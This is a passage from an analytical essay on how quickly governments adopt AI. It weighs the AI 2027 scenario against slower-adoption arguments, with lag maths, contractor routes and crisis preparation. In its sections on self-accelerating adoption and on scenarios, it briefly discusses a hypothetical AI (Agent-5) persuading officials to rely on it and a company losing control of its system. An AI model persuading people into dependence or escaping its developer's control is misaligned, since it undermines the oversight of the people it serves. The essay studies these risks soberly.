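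Much of the scenario requires only a few hundred people at the top to trust the system, and it does not depend on anyone replacing the computers that pay pensions. The scenario also keeps some delays. Even in 2028, new medicines move through the US drug regulator at a speed that is unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow".

The real Pentagon has gained access to AI faster than the fictional one. It signed contracts with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year before the contract in the story, and more than half its staff had tried GenAI.mil by September 2026. Later revisions to the forecast have mostly concerned the technology. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave "around 2030" as his new date, with a lot of uncertainty. He was talking about when very capable AI would arrive, not how fast officials would adopt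 it, and he said this before the large advances of 2026.

The best-known opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as criminal risk scores. Most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

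Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

The slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe fits most of the civilian records. But their essay explicitly excludes military AI, which includes Maven and GenAI.mil, two of the fastest cases. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the social effects of AI are hard to predict even from what it can do today. AI companions, for instance, took most observers by surprise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* separates two of their arguments. They expect slow effects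 on jobs because technology spreads slowly, but their answer to criminals and terrorists misusing AI is that society should invest heavily in its defences. Slow adoption doesn't help with misuse, and a government that is slow to adopt defensive tools is easier to attack.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a danger that could arise even if governments adopt AI slowly. Governments have served their people partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over more of this work, governments need people less and have less reason to listen to them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Competition keeps the process going, because a company or state that keeps people in these jobs falls behind one that replaces them with AI.

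Competition is weaker inside a government than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, since a pension office can't lose its claimants to a rival. Vaintrob points out that officials who try something new take a risk for little reward. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that states compete with each other. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, even if its own offices used no AI.

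Vaintrob worries about both slow and fast adoption. A government that falls behind may be unable to check AI companies' claims about safety or to keep up with lobbyists who use AI. A crisis may then push agencies to automate with little time for testing. By then the AI is likely to be more powerful, and agencies may have fewer suppliers to bargain with.

In April 2025, Vaintrob expected the gap in AI adoption between the US government and private companies to widen unless adoption became a top national priority, AI progress stalled, or the government took more control of AI development. Adoption has since become a much higher priority, at least at the Pentagon, and the gap in access may have narrowed. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. The Pentagon's share was higher about a year later, but it includes people who tried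 GenAI.mil only once, and use in companies has probably grown too.

### Does a fixed lag mean a growing gap?

Vaintrob argues that if AI improves faster than linearly, a government that stays a fixed length of time behind will fall further behind in capability. This is true if the capability gap is measured as a difference, but not always if it is measured as a ratio.

Let C(t) be the capability of the best AI at time t, and let the government use AI that is L years old. The difference is C(t) − C(t − L), and the ratio is C(t)/C(t − L). Suppose capability grows at a steady exponential rate g, so that C(t) = C₀e^(gt). The difference is then

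C(t) × (1 − e^(−gL))

which grows as fast as capability itself. The ratio is e^(gL), which never changes. If the growth rate g also rises over time, both the difference and the ratio grow.

The table shows three invented paths for a government that is always 18 months behind.

| Path of the best AI | Difference in years 2, 4 and 6 | Ratio in years 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, C = 1 + t | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.4, 1.3 |
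| Steady exponential, C = 2^t | 2.6, 10.3, 41.4 | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 |
| Accelerating, C = 2^(t²/4) | 1.0, 13.0, 478.6 | 1.9, 5.4, 15.3 |

*AI 2027* describes a case in which progress accelerates. In August 2027, the leading Chinese developer is only two months behind OpenBrain, but its AI speeds up research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain's. Kokotajlo and colleagues also give China far fewer chips, so the delay may not explain all of the difference in speedup.

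Scores on ARC-AGI-2 show how much an 18-month lag can matter. Each puzzle in the test requires the solver to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). An agency still using o3 at that point would have had a model that failed nearly all the puzzles the best model could solve.

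This example is close to the worst case because those 18 months cover almost the whole rise in scores. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so an agency that is 18 months behind in May 2028 will be able to use GPT-6.2 Astra and will trail the best model by at most 4.2 points. On this test, a fixed lag produces a gap that grows and then nearly disappears.

Many government tasks similarly reach a point where a better model adds nothing, such as when software already reads every payslip correctly. The lag matters more when an agency faces opponents who are also improving, as when it looks for fraud or defends its network. The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from puzzles, so they are a poor guide to how well either model would weigh medical evidence in a disability claim.

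### Updates without a new purchase

The fixed-lag argument assumes that the age of an agency's AI equals the length of its adoption process. This is roughly true of software that an agency installs and doesn't update, but much less true of a hosted service, which runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can replace the model, and staff can use the new one through the same login.

Suppose an agency takes 18 months to approve a chatbot, and the supplier then gives it each new model two months after the public release. The agency has no chatbot for the first 18 months, but after that it is only two months behind. If capability doubles every year, the best public model is then about 1.1 times as capable as the agency's, compared with 2.8 times if the agency were always 18 months behind.

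Anthropic says AI has spread fast partly because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and needs no specialised training. American rules now also make updates easier by letting cloud companies notify agencies of a major change instead of waiting for approval. This ease of adoption is one of the better arguments for a fast scenario. If something like Agent-5 appeared in 2027, the Pentagon would already have the contracts, the network and well over a million users familiar with the software.

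Several things limit this advantage. Suppliers may give governments a reduced version, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil. Classified networks need their own approvals. A better model in the same chat window still can't use pension records unless someone has connected it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economist Paul David's history of electricity, in which productivity barely rose for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factories benefited only after their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity.

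Automatic updates become a problem once software decides cases. If the supplier changes the model on Tuesday, an office might refuse a claim on Monday and grant an identical one on Wednesday. An agency that wants to treat people consistently, or to defend its testing in court, has good reason to keep one version until it has tested the next. This reintroduces a lag, but only for as long as the testing takes.

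### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

People who expect rapid change often argue that past lags don't apply to very capable AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises their argument that such systems might adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job in ways that today's AI cannot. Sceptics answer that earlier technologies took decades to transform economies, and that people should measure how deeply organisations rely on AI instead of how many users have signed up.

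The argument that AI will speed up adoption is convincing for buying software and connecting it to old records. But even if AI made both steps instant, a system that decides cases would still take about seven years to adopt on the central estimate, because people would have to authorise it and learn to rely on it.

Another obstacle, Narayanan and Kapoor note, is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each place. Staff at a benefits office may know, for example, that one local employer always reports its wages a month late. An AI that learns on the job could pick this up, but only after the office has let it handle cases.

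Agent-5 overcomes these obstacles partly because it is charming and persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that the persuasion tests they examined involved only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

Even if they are right, officials could still come to depend on AI, because using a good adviser is usually in their interest. A minister who is better prepared for every meeting because of AI has no reason to stop using it. The prediction matters more once the adviser recommends something that would harm the minister or the country. The historical lags can't settle what would happen then, because none of the earlier software could generate arguments for its own adoption.

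### Routes around formal adoption

The lags measure how long organisations take to adopt software. Individual officials can start relying on AI much sooner, and this may not appear in any contract or inventory.

The simplest route to rapid adoption is an official using a chatbot. Suppose a visa officer has an approved assistant for writing letters and 60 applications to finish by Friday. She pastes in her notes on a difficult case and asks whether the applicant is likely to go home when the visa expires. If she copies the answer into the file as her reason, the software has moved from adoption level two to level four in an afternoon. Her department has bought nothing new, and her manager may never find out.

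Governments can adopt AI faster across whole programmes by using contractors. In June 2025 the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance for older people, announced that technology companies would use AI to help check whether it should pay for certain treatments. The checks began in six states about six months later, in January 2026. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they earn more when they refuse more. A licensed clinician has to confirm each refusal, but the clinician works under one of these companies. A government may also not know which AI its contractors use, as the Pentagon found when it tried to remove Claude from its suppliers' systems.

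Staff cuts can make a trial hard to reverse. An office that tests software while keeping all its assessors can return to the old method the next day. An office that has dismissed half of them must first recruit and train replacements, and recruitment alone takes the US government 87 days on average. Canada made the mistake of cutting staff too early when it introduced its Phoenix payroll system.

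AI can reach core government decisions most quickly through political leaders who use chatbots themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

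Both cases show that a powerful person can use a new model on the day it comes out, though neither shows AI deciding anything. If most of a cabinet consulted the same model before a budget meeting, a mistake or bias in the model could affect the whole country's spending, even though the finance ministry's own software had not changed.

These routes reach fewer decisions than formal adoption. An official who uses a chatbot still has to enter each decision, so the software can't settle a million claims overnight. Informal use therefore matters most where a few people make very large decisions and colleagues have little chance to check their reasoning.

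### Preparing for a rushed adoption

Vaintrob proposes that people outside government prepare for when agencies suddenly want AI. Experts could join standby teams that agencies could borrow at short notice. Others could continuously test the leading AI systems, write instructions for adopting them as safely as possible in a hurry, and build tools that agencies can deploy quickly.

One objection is that agencies would have to adopt these tools too. During a crisis, officials would need to approve unfamiliar software, buy it and train people to use it, which might take as long as building their own. The fast cases support this objection, since Britain's furlough scheme and Ukraine's wartime payments both relied on staff, suppliers or software already in place.

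Finishing the slow steps in advance can avoid some of the delay. A supplier can get its security certification and agree a framework contract years before anyone places an order. People are easier to bring in than software, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, other levels of government and some non-profit organisations. However, the Act does not cover staff of ordinary companies, where many of the leading AI experts work.

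Agencies in a crisis will probably use some tool, and if none has been prepared, they may use a worse one. Under pressure, people may improvise something like the DOGE engineer's program for choosing contracts to cancel, which read only the beginning of each contract. A tested tool could have avoided that mistake even if officials had adopted it just as hastily.

People outside government seldom have access to real pension records, so they can't rehearse connecting a tool to them. Their preparation is therefore most useful for work that doesn't depend on the old systems, such as testing a new model or analysing reports during an emergency. Agencies would have to run the rehearsals for payments themselves. Vaintrob also argues that safeguards should be easy to follow, because agencies short of time will drop the burdensome ones.

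### Which scenarios do the lags affect?

| Scenario | Effect of the lags |
|---|---|
| AI settles most individual cases across a large government within three years of being able to | Much less likely |
| Ordinary agencies let AI manage a national economic upheaval within about a year | Less likely |
| AI becomes the principal basis of most casework | Delayed |
| Governments gradually come to need their citizens less | Delayed |
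| A few leaders rely on the same AI adviser | Almost no effect |
| A government automates a simple payment in an emergency | Almost no effect |
| An AI company loses control of its own system | Almost no effect |
| A government falls behind the companies it regulates, then adopts AI in a rush | More likely |

In *AI 2027*, AI is managing the economic upheaval from inside government about a year after the public release of an AI that is better than a typical OpenBrain employee. The central estimate for a government agency to adopt an advisory tool is about seven years. If each agency is either fast at every stage or slow at every stage, the assumption most favorable to quick adoption, the probability of finishing within a year is about 2%, or about 6% if the agency has already bought and approved the software. The scenario would also require several agencies to succeed at once. It is more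 plausible if Agent-5 works mainly by advising a few people at the top, who then give the orders.

Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time. Ten more years before AI handles most casework would give courts time to review the early systems and legislatures time to decide which decisions must stay with people. But the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue throughout those years, and it might be harder to notice because it is slow.

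The table is a poor guide to military use. Maven took six to eight years to become routine, so a military starting from nothing would probably need years, but the American military has already done that work. Letting the software choose targets without review might now take little more than an order and a change of settings, and wartime pressure favours speed. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the buying of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow" and ordered many changes to speed it up. It also warns that soldiers may become too willing to follow the software's recommendations.

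Almost all the measured lags come from democracies. A one-party state may get legal permission faster, but it can still have old computer systems and officials who fear being blamed for mistakes. China matters as much as the United States in *AI 2027*, yet there seem to be no comparable public records of how long its ministries take to adopt software.
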